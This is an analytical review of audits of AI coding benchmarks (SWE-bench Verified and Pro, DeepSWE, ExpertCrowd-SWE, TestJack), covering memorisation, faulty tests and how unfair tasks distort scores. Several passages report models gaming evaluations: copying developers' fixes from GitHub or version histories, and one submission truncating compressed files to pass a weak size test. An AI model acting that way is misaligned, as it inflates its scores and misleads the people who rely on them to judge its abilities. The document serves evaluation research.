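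Anthropic agrees that memorisation occurs. In one case, Mythos Preview had already written and tested its own solution when it seemed to recall the developers' patch and reproduced their helper functions exactly. To measure the effect, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability of memorisation, and told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A second check looked for copied comments. If either check flagged any model's attempt at a task, Anthropic left that task out for all models.

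At Anthropic's main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three benchmarks, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified the lead was originally 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained. The lead stayed substantial at other settings. Mythos Preview also improved on internal benchmarks that aren't in any training data. Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement.

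That reasonably answers whether Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6, but it is much weaker evidence of whether 93.9% accurately measures what the model can do. The checks look for copied code and comments, so they could easily miss a model that remembers one parameter name and writes the rest itself. Remembering that name may be all the model needs to pass an overly strict test. Anthropic also notes that its results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder flagged tasks.

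Outsiders can't examine the filter's results closely. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it again said that the improvement remained when the flagged tasks were excluded. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* criticises the company for not identifying those tasks or giving the score without them.

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, accepts that the benchmark has reached its limit but disputes that contamination makes it invalid. In an online discussion of OpenAI's article *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, he called the benchmark "saturated at 93.9%" but thought models below that score could still improve. In June, Press (2026) argued that models don't memorise the answers, since scores on such benchmarks start near 0% even though the data is public.

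The low early scores show that training on public code isn't enough to solve the tasks. But the first models to attempt SWE-bench finished training before it was published, and newer models may have memorised more. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, where models had to continue the developers' code, exact matches rose from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Opus 4.

Epoch AI also still runs the benchmark, on 484 of the 500 tasks. Its SWE-bench Verified page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the 2025 estimate of 5% to 10%. Epoch AI blocks internet access during its tests and deletes the part of each project's version history that comes after the issue report, because it contains the developers' fix. These measures stop a model from looking up the fix, but they can't remove what the model learned in training.

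## The 2026 audits of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro on 23 February 2026 after looking for signs that models had memorised its tasks, but before reviewing the tasks for faults. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* cites that recommendation as the reason for testing the coding model it introduces on Pro.

### A hundred random tasks

One objection appeared the next day. *Every benchmark is broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had described an audit of Terminal-Bench 2 done with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. The same writer now applied a similar method to 100 random Pro tasks and concluded that Pro was much worse than SWE-bench Verified.

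In the Terminal-Bench audit, Claude read each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. It gave 15 tasks a 3 or lower. The writer checked these, decided two were false alarms and did not feel qualified to judge three others. For SWE-bench Pro, the writer also looked for tests that were too strict.

Many of Pro's tests turned out to be too lenient. One task comes from NodeBB, a program for running online forums. The task is to let users register with only an invitation token, but both tests also supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one could pass.

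The writer guessed that Scale had accepted any code change that came with modified tests. In this case, the developers had only adapted existing tests to a function's new inputs. Such a test fails on the old code, because the function doesn't accept the new inputs, and passes on the new code, so it counts as a fail-to-pass test even if it never checks the new feature.

Another test requires incorrect behaviour. Flipt is a tool for switching software features on and off for particular users. Its developers mistakenly made the condition "is not one of" work exactly like "is one of". They corrected this later, but the Pro task uses the earlier tests. One checks whether 3 is not one of the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, and passes only if the answer is "false", so a correct implementation fails. Scale had confirmed that every gold patch passed its tests, but that check can't find an error that the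 gold patch and the tests share.

The writer also complained of "requirements inflation". In a task from Tutanota, an encrypted email service, the tests check the main function, but the requirements section over-specifies the task by adding implementation details that no test checks.

The post calls both lenient tests and inflated requirements the most common problem, so it is unclear which is more common. Both make tasks easier. But a reader who had audited the whole public set replied that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

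### A competitor counts wrong grades

In May 2026, Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, published an audit of how often Pro's tests give the wrong grade. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. An AI judge decided whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. Datacurve rounds these differently on its website, to 25% and 8%.

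The 900 attempts on Pro cover only 30 tasks. If a test requires an unstated name, it will reject most correct patches for the same reason, so extra attempts at that task add little information. With 30 tasks, the 24% could easily be off by 15 percentage points in either direction. That figure also depends on the AI judge, because a judge that accepts incorrect patches makes the tests look too strict.

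A rejection rate of 24% for every model would limit even a perfect agent to 76%, but the best reported score on Pro soon reached 80.3%. Either the sample contained an unusually large number of strict tests, or the strongest models are better at guessing what the tests require.

Datacurve had an obvious interest in the result, and its own benchmark, DeepSWE, did far better, with error rates of 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve's website describes Pro's tasks as single-file changes, although Deng and colleagues report an average of 4.1 files. In *TESTJACK*, Yao and colleagues classed 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks as underspecified, meaning that the reference solution met a requirement that the text didn't state and that most of the successful models had skipped.

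### OpenAI's second audit

OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks in July 2026. An automated filter examined each task's text, tests, and attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways.

In one review, Codex-based AI agents examined each task with access to its repository and a working test environment. They could run the tests, read the surrounding code and study how models had failed. OpenAI gave them this access so they could distinguish real underspecification from ambiguity that the project's code and conventions resolve.

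The agents examined each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

Coding agents can misjudge a test even when they have access to the repository. The Zhejiang researchers saw agents search Django's code and still accept a test for a warning that no one could have guessed.

In the other review, five experienced software engineers judged each task from its text, tests and gold patch before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI says that "not broken" was not the most common label for any of the 286 tasks, but doesn't explain why the other 37 didn't count as broken. The engineers also rated severity, so they may have considered those faults minor.

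The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they may have expected to find something wrong. As in its February audit, OpenAI does not report reviewing any unflagged tasks for comparison, so some of the other 445 may be broken too.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types: overly strict tests, low-coverage tests, "underspecified prompts" (its new name for unstated requirements) and misleading prompts. A misleading prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. In one Open Library task, the agent has to write out entries from a book's table of contents. The prompt specifies the format down to individual characters and shows one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden test requires two.

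The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. This figure measures agreement on what kind of fault a task has, not on whether it has one. It somewhat overstates that agreement because the engineers often chose several categories for one task, which gave them more chances to match.

The engineers and the agents differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). Even the engineers' figure may be too low, because OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which rarely reveal lenient tests. This could explain why lenient tests were so prominent in the LessWrong audit, where Claude was specifically assigned to look for them, but were a minority of the faults in OpenAI's audit.

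OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of Pro. It called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers, but The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that it didn't name a replacement. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

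### Blaming the text or the test

In its earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI described unstated requirements as a fault of the tests, which it called "wide". Under the new name, the same mismatch counts as a fault of the text.

Either description is often correct. The Open Library task could be repaired by adding a space to the text or removing one from the test. The choice matters more in sympy's `nthroot_mod` task, where the text includes one issue report and the tests cover three. Adding the two missing reports would make the task fair but difficult, because it needs a new algorithm, while removing the tests for them would leave a task that takes only a couple of lines to fix.

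Aggarwal and Hu take the text as given and ask whether every reasonable fix would pass, so they would class many of OpenAI's underspecified prompts as overly strict tests. Two reviewers can agree on every fact about a task and still categorize it differently, which may explain some of the cases where OpenAI's engineers and agents disagreed.

This makes the audits' totals easier to compare than their categories, but even the totals measure different things:

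| Audit | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Datacurve | 900 attempts at 30 random tasks | 24% of correct patches rejected, 8.5% of wrong ones accepted |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 286 flagged tasks out of 731 | 200 broken tasks (27.4%) |
| OpenAI, engineers | The same 286 tasks | 249 broken tasks (34.1%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 tasks | 258 tasks with overly strict tests (35.3%) |

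Aggarwal and Hu's figure is the most surprising because it covers only tests that reject correct fixes, yet it is higher than OpenAI's totals for all four types of fault. Their two AI judges read every task in full, whereas OpenAI's reviewers saw only the tasks that the filter sent them. But the judges couldn't see the repositories, so they may have flagged details that a project's conventions would settle.

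Another project had already identified 45 Pro tasks as too strict, and the judges caught 35 of them (78%). The judges' false-alarm rate on Pro is unknown because there are no Pro tasks that everyone accepts as sound. If it were 4%, as on Verified, the true share of overly strict Pro tasks would be about 42%, compared with about 32% if it were 15%. Both estimates assume that the judges catch about 78% of all overly strict Pro tasks.

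The same judges flagged only 23% of SWE-bench Verified. They also gave their most severe rating to 45% of the flagged Pro tasks, compared with a third of the flagged Verified tasks. Scale's added requirements and interface sections were supposed to prevent this problem, and the judges treated everything in those sections as specified. Pro's larger changes probably make its tests depend on more details than its writers managed to specify.

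### Scale AI's corrected version

Scale fixed some small faults on 9 February, before any of these audits, when Deng and colleagues removed some unit tests, including tests that only worked in 2025. In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presented a new, much more heavily revised public set from Scale and the company Reflection AI. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. The table counts each task once, under its main fault.

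| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading program or test environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the text doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Text gives away details of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Text contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 repaired or discarded tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but this doesn't mean two thirds of the tasks were unfair. About half of the 480 had problems only with the grading set-up, such as a script that ran a project's entire test suite when it needed only one part. Without these and the "other" cases, 212 tasks remain, or 29% of the benchmark, which is very close to OpenAI's estimate. The match may be partly luck, because most of the 119 repairs to unstated requirements are short additions from a final review of the whole set, and models might have inferred some of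 those details anyway.

Dan and colleagues repaired the task text and left the tests alone. They required the text to state any behaviour that the gold patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how to implement it. They discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the developers happened to write their code, since describing those details would give the solution away. In their view, weakening a test to fit the text changes what the benchmark measures. Aggarwal and Hu loosened tests in their experiment, which avoids adding hints but risks accepting wrong patches.

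The new version also removes some hints. The original text of one Tutanota task specified which block of error-handling code to change inside the `decrypt` function. The rewritten text describes only the error that users of the function should receive.

A task from the security scanner Vuls illustrates the more common repair. An agent has to make the program list the applications installed on a Mac. When the program can't read an application's name, the hidden test requires it to use the folder name without the `.app` ending, so that `Sample.app` becomes `Sample`. The original text didn't mention removing the ending and required names to be preserved exactly. No agent passed. After the researchers added the rule to the text, all five systems they tested solved the task.

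They report the same pattern more widely. Of 27 tasks with repaired text, 18 had original versions that no agent configuration tried could solve, and all the leading systems now solve 15. This is close to the before-and-after comparison that OpenAI's 2024 review lacked. The leading systems may include newer models than the original runs did, but better models are unlikely to explain most of the change when the missing detail was as arbitrary as the one in Vuls.

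Deng and colleagues had people check Pro from the start, but none of these checks required anyone to solve a task from its text. Dan and colleagues added this step by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, write a solution from the revised text. They put the revision into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

This is a much better check than asking people whether a text looks clear. It isn't conclusive, because one engineer may happen to guess the same detail as the original developer. The time is also surprisingly short. The 23 engineers spent 404 hours in total, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that Scale's last two AI audits had flagged. If this includes writing the solutions, the tasks must be quicker than the hours to days that Deng and colleagues had estimated. (These are not OpenAI's 200 tasks. Scale's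 audits ran after two earlier rounds of repair, and the engineers rejected the flags on 45 of them.)

Internet access can hide unfair tasks, because an agent that downloads the developers' solution gets every hidden name and message with it and can pass tests that would reject its own correct work. During the revision, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the developers' solutions from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. Once they blocked GitHub, only 237 of these tasks were still solved. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair project that revised 102 tasks, also blocked such sites. According to Dan and colleagues, 186 of one model's passes then became failures and 15 failures became passes.

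On the corrected set, with the internet blocked, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and every task was solved by at least one of the tested systems. Few of the remaining tasks can therefore have impossible tests, unless the models memorized the fixes during training, which Dan and colleagues can't rule out.

Such scores reveal much less about lenient tests. The engineers discarded tasks with poor coverage rather than writing new tests for them. In one of these, a flipt task, a cache that stores nothing and never finds anything would pass. The table lists only 34 tasks for tests that check too little, about half as many as OpenAI's engineers had found. One of Scale's last two audits started from failed attempts, where lenient tests rarely show up, and the other had an AI model compare the text with the tests and the gold patch without running any code. Some of the 99.4% may therefore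 be incomplete fixes that nobody has noticed.

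## Tasks written from scratch and tests adapted to each submission

Scale AI's repairs kept SWE-bench's basic method of taking tests from a change that a project's developers had already made. Those developers wrote the tests to confirm their own code, not to grade other people's solutions. In May 2026, Datacurve released DeepSWE, a new benchmark by experienced developers, shortly before OpenAI called for benchmarks of that kind.

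DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Shi (2026), a Datacurve engineer, says in the talk *DeepSWE* that the task writers are often maintainers or core contributors. They think up a change that the project doesn't have, then write the prompt, a solution and the tests. Epoch AI notes that these solutions are never added to the projects, so they are less likely to end up in training data.

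*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes one task involving ABS, a programming language in which `value[start:end]` selects part of a list or string. The agent has to add a third component, `value[start:end:step]`, so that a program can, for example, take every second item or go through a list backwards.

Writing the prompt and the tests together should prevent most problems with hidden names, because the writer can include any name the tests use in the prompt. According to the dataset card for Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the tests accept any solution that behaves correctly, whatever its internal names or structure. The average prompt has 2,158 characters, less than half the SWE-bench Pro average, while the average reference solution has 668 lines. Shi concedes that some prompts still hint at a method, because agents might otherwise make no progress. He also says that the benchmark underrepresents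 finding bugs and reorganising existing code.

In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each of the first release's 113 reference solutions against its own tests. All of them failed at first because Kim's computer lacked a component that the grading program needed. After Kim fixed that, four still failed, even when run alone. The tests may have been wrong or unreliable, or the software they depend on may have changed since Datacurve built the tasks. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports fixing outdated dependencies and removing unreliable tests, with little effect on overall scores.

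### Graders that give partial credit

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with much more thorough checks on its graders. The benchmark comes from Toptal, a network of freelance professionals, and its 100 change requests cover 87 projects and 11 languages. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

An engineer first drafts the request and a grading plan, and can build the task only after a reviewer approves the draft. A task may depend on unwritten conventions that an agent can discover in the repository. It must not depend on facts that appear nowhere in the repository, or accept only one implementation without signalling this in the request. This division between fair and unfair tasks roughly matches the distinction between ambiguity and underspecification.

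Each grader has a list of criteria, typically about ten, whose weights add up to 1. Nearly all are automated checks of what the program does. An agent earns the weight of each criterion it meets, with two exceptions:

- A **blocker** is an essential criterion. Failing it caps the score, for example at 0.60, so a solution that would otherwise earn 0.85 gets 0.60.
- A **gate** is a condition such as leaving the project's existing tests untouched. Failing it reduces the score to zero.

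Partial credit limits the harm from an unfair check. On SWE-bench, one test for an unstated detail makes a good solution fail, but here it might lower the score by a tenth. An unfair blocker or gate would still lower it a lot. On one task for Asynq, which manages queues of background jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on all five attempts, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues present this as a gate catching behaviour that ordinary tests would reward. But they don't say which condition the two models violated, and the same scores could result if the models interpreted an ambiguous request differently from its author.

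### What the control patches catch

Toptal accepts a task only if its grader gives full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the unchanged code and a change that only adds a comment. This check would have exposed the four failures that Kim found in DeepSWE.

Nearly half of the tasks also come with control patches that the grader must classify correctly. For 42 tasks, these include lazy or do-nothing patches that must score low. For 30, they include cheating patches that must fail, such as ones that edit the tests or work only on the inputs the grader uses. Thirty-five tasks have alternative correct solutions that must pass.

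The cheating patches guard well against the crudest forms of low coverage, but a grader can reject all of them and still accept a solution with an honest mistake that nobody anticipated. The alternative solutions address overly strict tests, but 65 tasks have none, and someone who knows what the grader checks will tend to write an alternative that passes. A senior engineer reviews every task, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to solve it from the request alone, which Scale's second engineer did when repairing SWE-bench Pro.

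The models' attempts provide some evidence that the tasks can be solved as written. Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, so the request and repository probably contain enough information for those tasks. For any task that no model has completed, the only evidence that full marks are possible comes from an author who already knew the answer.

This matters because Toptal chose the final 100 tasks for their difficulty to current models, and selecting for difficulty also favours faulty tasks, as OpenAI found when it audited tasks that o3 kept failing. The hardest task is to add a new output format to a compiler called CirC, and all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7% on it. The task may just be very hard, but such close scores could also mean that the grader checks for something the request doesn't convey. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan an independent audit of their graders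 but haven't done one yet.

The table shows the results from October 2026, based on five attempts per task.

| Model | Score with partial credit | Attempts with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% |

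The share of attempts with full marks is the figure to compare with a resolve rate, because SWE-bench gives no credit for partial solutions. The difference between the top two models is small enough to be due to chance.

On DeepSWE that month, the top two scored about the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with all four between 71.4% and 72.3%. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the scores of the same four span 34.8 percentage points. The benchmarks differ in their tasks, scoring and agent software, so it is hard to say which of these explains the contrast.

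### Testing each submission separately

Yao and colleagues kept existing tasks and added tests suited to each submission. Unlike UTBoost, their system, TestJack, examines individual submissions, and unlike PatchDiff, it doesn't rely on people to decide which differences are errors. It audits submissions that have passed a benchmark's official tests, in five steps:

1. An AI agent using GPT-5.5 divides the prompt into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover.
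2. It examines the submission for code that the tests never run, attempts to game the tests, and ordinary mistakes. It writes a new test for each suspected gap.
3. It runs the new test on the gold patch, or on the author's solution if the task was written from scratch, and keeps the test only if that solution passes.
4. It runs the test on the submission.
5. If the submission fails, a second agent rereads the prompt and judges whether it asked for the tested behaviour. This agent may not use the gold patch to infer requirements.

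One surviving test is enough to refute a submission. In the ABS task, one submission assigned values to a stepped slice by copying them one at a time. This works when the values come from a separate list, as they did in the official tests. But if a program assigns a list to its own reversed slice, with `a[::-1] = a`, the submission overwrites values it still needs to read, so `[1, 2, 3]` becomes `[1, 2, 1]` instead of `[3, 2, 1]`.

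Another DeepSWE submission exploited a weak official test, which checked that one compressed file was smaller than another. Whenever the file was too large, the submission cut off the end, leaving a file that could not be decompressed. Running a cheating control patch of this kind would have exposed the weak test before release.

TestJack examined a SWE-bench Pro task from the music server Navidrome. The task is to make the program find an album's image files and store their locations in a new database column. The only required test checks that the program finds `cover.jpg`. GPT-5.6 Sol's submission passed without creating the column. It failed TestJack's new test, which checks for the column, and some of Navidrome's existing tests, which the benchmark doesn't run.

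### The assumption behind the audit

TestJack assumes that three sets of behaviour are nested:

tested by the benchmark ⊆ required by the prompt ⊆ present in the gold patch

In the Navidrome task, finding image files belongs to all three sets. Creating the column belongs to the second and third but not the first, and TestJack searches this gap. The gold patch also contains choices that nobody asked for. These lie outside the second set, and a submission should be free to make them differently.

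The official tests may check behaviour that the prompt doesn't require, which breaks the first part of the assumption. Correct submissions then fail. TestJack examines only submissions that passed, so it can lower a resolve rate but never raise it. Snorkel AI's validation agent in *Senior SWE-Bench*, by contrast, adapts tests partly so that unusual correct solutions can pass.

TestJack discards valid tests when the prompt requires something that the gold patch doesn't do. In SWE-bench Pro's flipt task, for example, the developers had mistakenly made "is not one of" work like "is one of". A correct test of "is not one of" would fail on the gold patch, so TestJack would discard it.

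The gold patch may also fail the official tests, and then neither can serve as a standard. Yao and colleagues say that benchmark makers largely rule this out by checking their reference solutions. But the version of DeepSWE that Yao's team audited dates from the day after Kim reported four such failures.

### One in three passing submissions refuted

The audit covered 8,862 submissions from five benchmarks. SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, two collections of newly written tasks, contributed only 15 tasks between them.

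| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Refuted | Resolve rate before | Resolve rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) | 50.6% | 33.2% |

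The overall figures mostly reflect DeepSWE, which accounts for 80% of the refuted submissions. They don't show that its tests are worse than those of SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE's prompts ask for large features with many rules, so a submission has more chances to break one. A short bug report states few requirements, so TestJack has little to check a submission against.

The DeepSWE result is still very different from that of Datacurve's own audit, which found that the tests accepted only 0.3% of wrong patches. If TestJack's refutations are right, the tests accepted at least 27% of wrong patches, even if every submission that failed the official tests was wrong. The AI judge in Datacurve's audit may have overlooked mistakes that appear only with particular inputs. TestJack searches for such inputs and refutes a submission over a single broken requirement, however minor.

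Every refutation comes with a test that anyone can rerun, which is better evidence than a model's judgement alone. Running the test proves that the submission and the gold patch behave differently, but not that the prompt required the gold patch's behaviour. TestJack relies on a model's reading of the prompt to decide that. Yao and colleagues don't report having people check a random sample of the refutations.

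A cheaper version of TestJack gives some evidence of how reliable these judgements are. It first writes tests for requirements that the official tests miss, then audits up to three randomly chosen submissions per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. For example, one DeepSWE task involves storing cookies for httpx, a Python library for web requests. An audit found that one submission dropped the "Secure" mark when importing a cookie, so the program could send that cookie over an unencrypted connection. TestJack then ran a test for this bug on the other submissions.

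The cheaper version cost about 85% less on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. It refuted 1,863 submissions, while the full version refuted 1,265. Both refuted only about 916 of the same submissions, or 41% of those that at least one version refuted. Either the full version missed hundreds of faulty submissions, or the cheaper one rejected hundreds of acceptable ones. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to underspecified prompts.

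### When most models skip a requirement

To decide whether the prompt or the submission is at fault, TestJack first checks whether it can quote a passage that states the requirement. If it can, every submission that fails the test is refuted, no matter how many models made the same mistake.

TestJack decides whether an unstated requirement is ambiguous by counting how many models skip it. A model counts as skipping the requirement if most of its passing submissions fail the new test. If more than half of the models skip it, TestJack classifies the requirement as ambiguous and attributes the failures to the prompt. Otherwise, it treats the requirement as one a reader could have inferred and refutes the submissions that fail.

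By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (25.7%) have an underspecified prompt. These tasks aren't necessarily unfair, because the official tests don't check the ambiguous requirements. They would become unfair if Datacurve added TestJack's tests without changing the prompts.

The rule works well in a task from Textual, a library for building programs that run in a text terminal. The agent has to add a flag called `is_following_end` to a scrolling log, but the prompt doesn't define it. When the log is empty and automatic scrolling is off, the reference solution sets the flag to false because the log isn't following new entries, while all 30 passing submissions set it to true because the view is already at the end. Both readings make sense, and one more sentence in the prompt would make clear which is intended.

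But models can also skip a requirement that is clear. Suppose an agent adds a page to a website where every existing page checks that the user has logged in. A competent developer would include the check without being told. If most models left it out, TestJack would attribute the omission to an unclear prompt and not count it against any of them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that agents may recognise an unstated requirement and still skip it, because their training rewards only what tests check, or may all misread a task the same way.

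Conversely, models with similar training may make the same arbitrary choice as the task's author. A model that makes another reasonable choice would then be in the minority and be wrongly refuted.

The verdict also depends on which models are in the sample. If a new generation of models starts meeting a requirement, it no longer counts as ambiguous, even though the prompt is the same. On SWE-bench Verified and Pro, the audit covered only GPT-5.6 Sol, with two attempts per task. If both attempts pass but skip the same unstated requirement, no model in the sample has met it, so under the rule it isn't held against them. This may be one reason TestJack refuted fewer submissions on those benchmarks.

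Datacurve could use a better method for newly written tasks. It could ask each task's author what they intended, then have an engineer who hasn't seen the solution say what the prompt requires. If the two answers differed, the prompt would need another sentence, regardless of what the models had done.

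## What faulty tasks do to scores, rankings and decisions

Faulty tasks can raise or lower a resolve rate, and a simple formula shows by how much. Suppose a benchmark contains fair tasks, where the result depends on whether the model solved the problem, and unfair ones, where it depends on something else. Then:

score = (share of fair tasks × pass rate on fair tasks) + (share of unfair tasks × pass rate on unfair tasks)

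The pass rate on fair tasks comes closest to measuring the ability that readers want to know about. A model can pass an unfair task by guessing what the developers chose, remembering their fix, or submitting an incomplete fix that a low-coverage test accepts.

If 30% of tasks are unfair and a model passes 80% of the fair ones but only 60% of the unfair ones, it scores 74%, six points too low. If it instead passes all of the unfair ones, it scores 86%, six points too high. The number of unfair tasks alone therefore doesn't determine the size or direction of the error, which also depends on how often the model passes them.

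### Scores above the ceiling

Models can pass faulty tasks, so their scores can exceed the share of tasks that aren't faulty. OpenAI's February audit counted 82 faulty tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, which leaves 418, or 83.6%. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of Vals AI, a company that tests models, with 97.0%, or 485 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 of the other tasks, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones.

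OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, so a model that passed only the sound tasks could score at most about 70%. A table by R&D World (2026), compiled from the AI companies' own documents, lists 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 80.0% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives 80.3% for Fable 5, which has the same base model as Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 34% of them.

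That calculation treats every broken task as an obstacle, but a low-coverage test makes a task easier to pass. The engineers in OpenAI's audit judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, and for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the label they chose most often was low coverage. Excluding those tasks leaves 24.7%, which raises the ceiling to 75.3% and lowers the minimum to 20%. The real ceiling may be slightly lower, because the engineers often gave a task several labels and some low-coverage tests may also be too strict.

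| Estimate of unfair tasks | Share | Ceiling | Best score | Minimum pass rate on unfair tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified: Epoch AI, upper estimate | 10% | 90% | 97.0% | 70% |
| Verified: OpenAI | 16.4% | 83.6% | 97.0% | 82% |
| Verified: Aggarwal and Hu | 23% | 77% | 97.0% | 87% |
| Pro: OpenAI's engineers, without low coverage | 24.7% | 75.3% | 80.3% | 20% |
| Pro: OpenAI, overall | 30% | 70% | 80.3% | 34% |
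| Pro: Aggarwal and Hu | 35.3% | 64.7% | 80.3% | 44% |

The best score on Verified is above the ceiling even if only 5% of the tasks are faulty, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate. As with Mythos Preview's 93.9%, memory, good guesses and auditors' mistakes may all have contributed, but we can't tell from the score how much each mattered.

Opus 5's score still puts a lower limit on its pass rate on the fair tasks. Even if it passed all 82 faulty tasks, it also passed 403 of the other 418, so its pass rate on fair tasks is between 96.4% and 100%. For the 80.3% score on Pro, the range is much wider, from 72% to 100% if 30% of the tasks are unfair.

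Models can also look up the developers' fix. Hyrax (2026) describes a study by the company behind the coding tool Cursor of how models solved Pro's tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, at its Max setting, scored 87.1%, but in 63% of its successes it had taken the fix from the project's version history or the web. When the company sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell to 73.0%.

The model had looked up fixes for about 55% of the benchmark but lost only 14 points, so it could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks by itself. Its score of 73.0% is also below the 75.3% ceiling, so it could have reached that score without passing any unfair task. A score above the ceiling may therefore come partly from lookups, unless the tester has blocked them.

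### When a ranking survives

The same formula works for the difference between two models:

difference in score = (share of fair tasks × difference on fair tasks) + (share of unfair tasks × difference on unfair tasks)

If both models pass unfair tasks at the same rate, the second term is zero, so the better model stays ahead but by a smaller margin. If 30% of tasks are unfair, a ten-point lead on the fair tasks becomes a seven-point lead in the overall score.

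Faulty tasks can change the ranking when one model is better at passing them. Suppose model A passes 3 percentage points more of Pro's fair tasks than model B, which gives A a 2.1-point advantage in the overall score. B ties A if it passes 7 percentage points more of the unfair tasks, or about 15 of 219. A model could easily gain that many by having seen more of the projects' later code in training.

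A large lead is much less likely to come entirely from unfair tasks. Mythos 5 scored 21.7 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Pro. For unfair tasks to explain that whole gap, Mythos 5's pass rate on them would have to be 72 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's, which is hard to believe. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by only 5.7 points, with 64.3% against 58.6%. It could get that lead by passing 42 more of the unfair tasks than GPT-5.5, so *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* reasonably objects to calling it a win.

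The differences between the top scores on Verified are too small to be meaningful. Opus 5 leads Vals AI's leaderboard, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. All three ran in the same agent software, which makes the comparison fairer, but only four tasks separate first place from third. A score of 97% on 500 tasks has a margin of about 1.5 points either way from chance alone. Even on the newly written tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the top two models are too close to separate statistically.

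Differences in testing conditions can be larger than differences between models. In 2024, OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software around it. On Pro, R&D World's table lists Opus 4.8 at 69.2%, while Cursor reports 73.0% and 87.1%. Epoch AI warns on its SWE-bench Verified page that it significantly upgraded its agent software in February 2026, so part of any rise in scores since then may come from the software.

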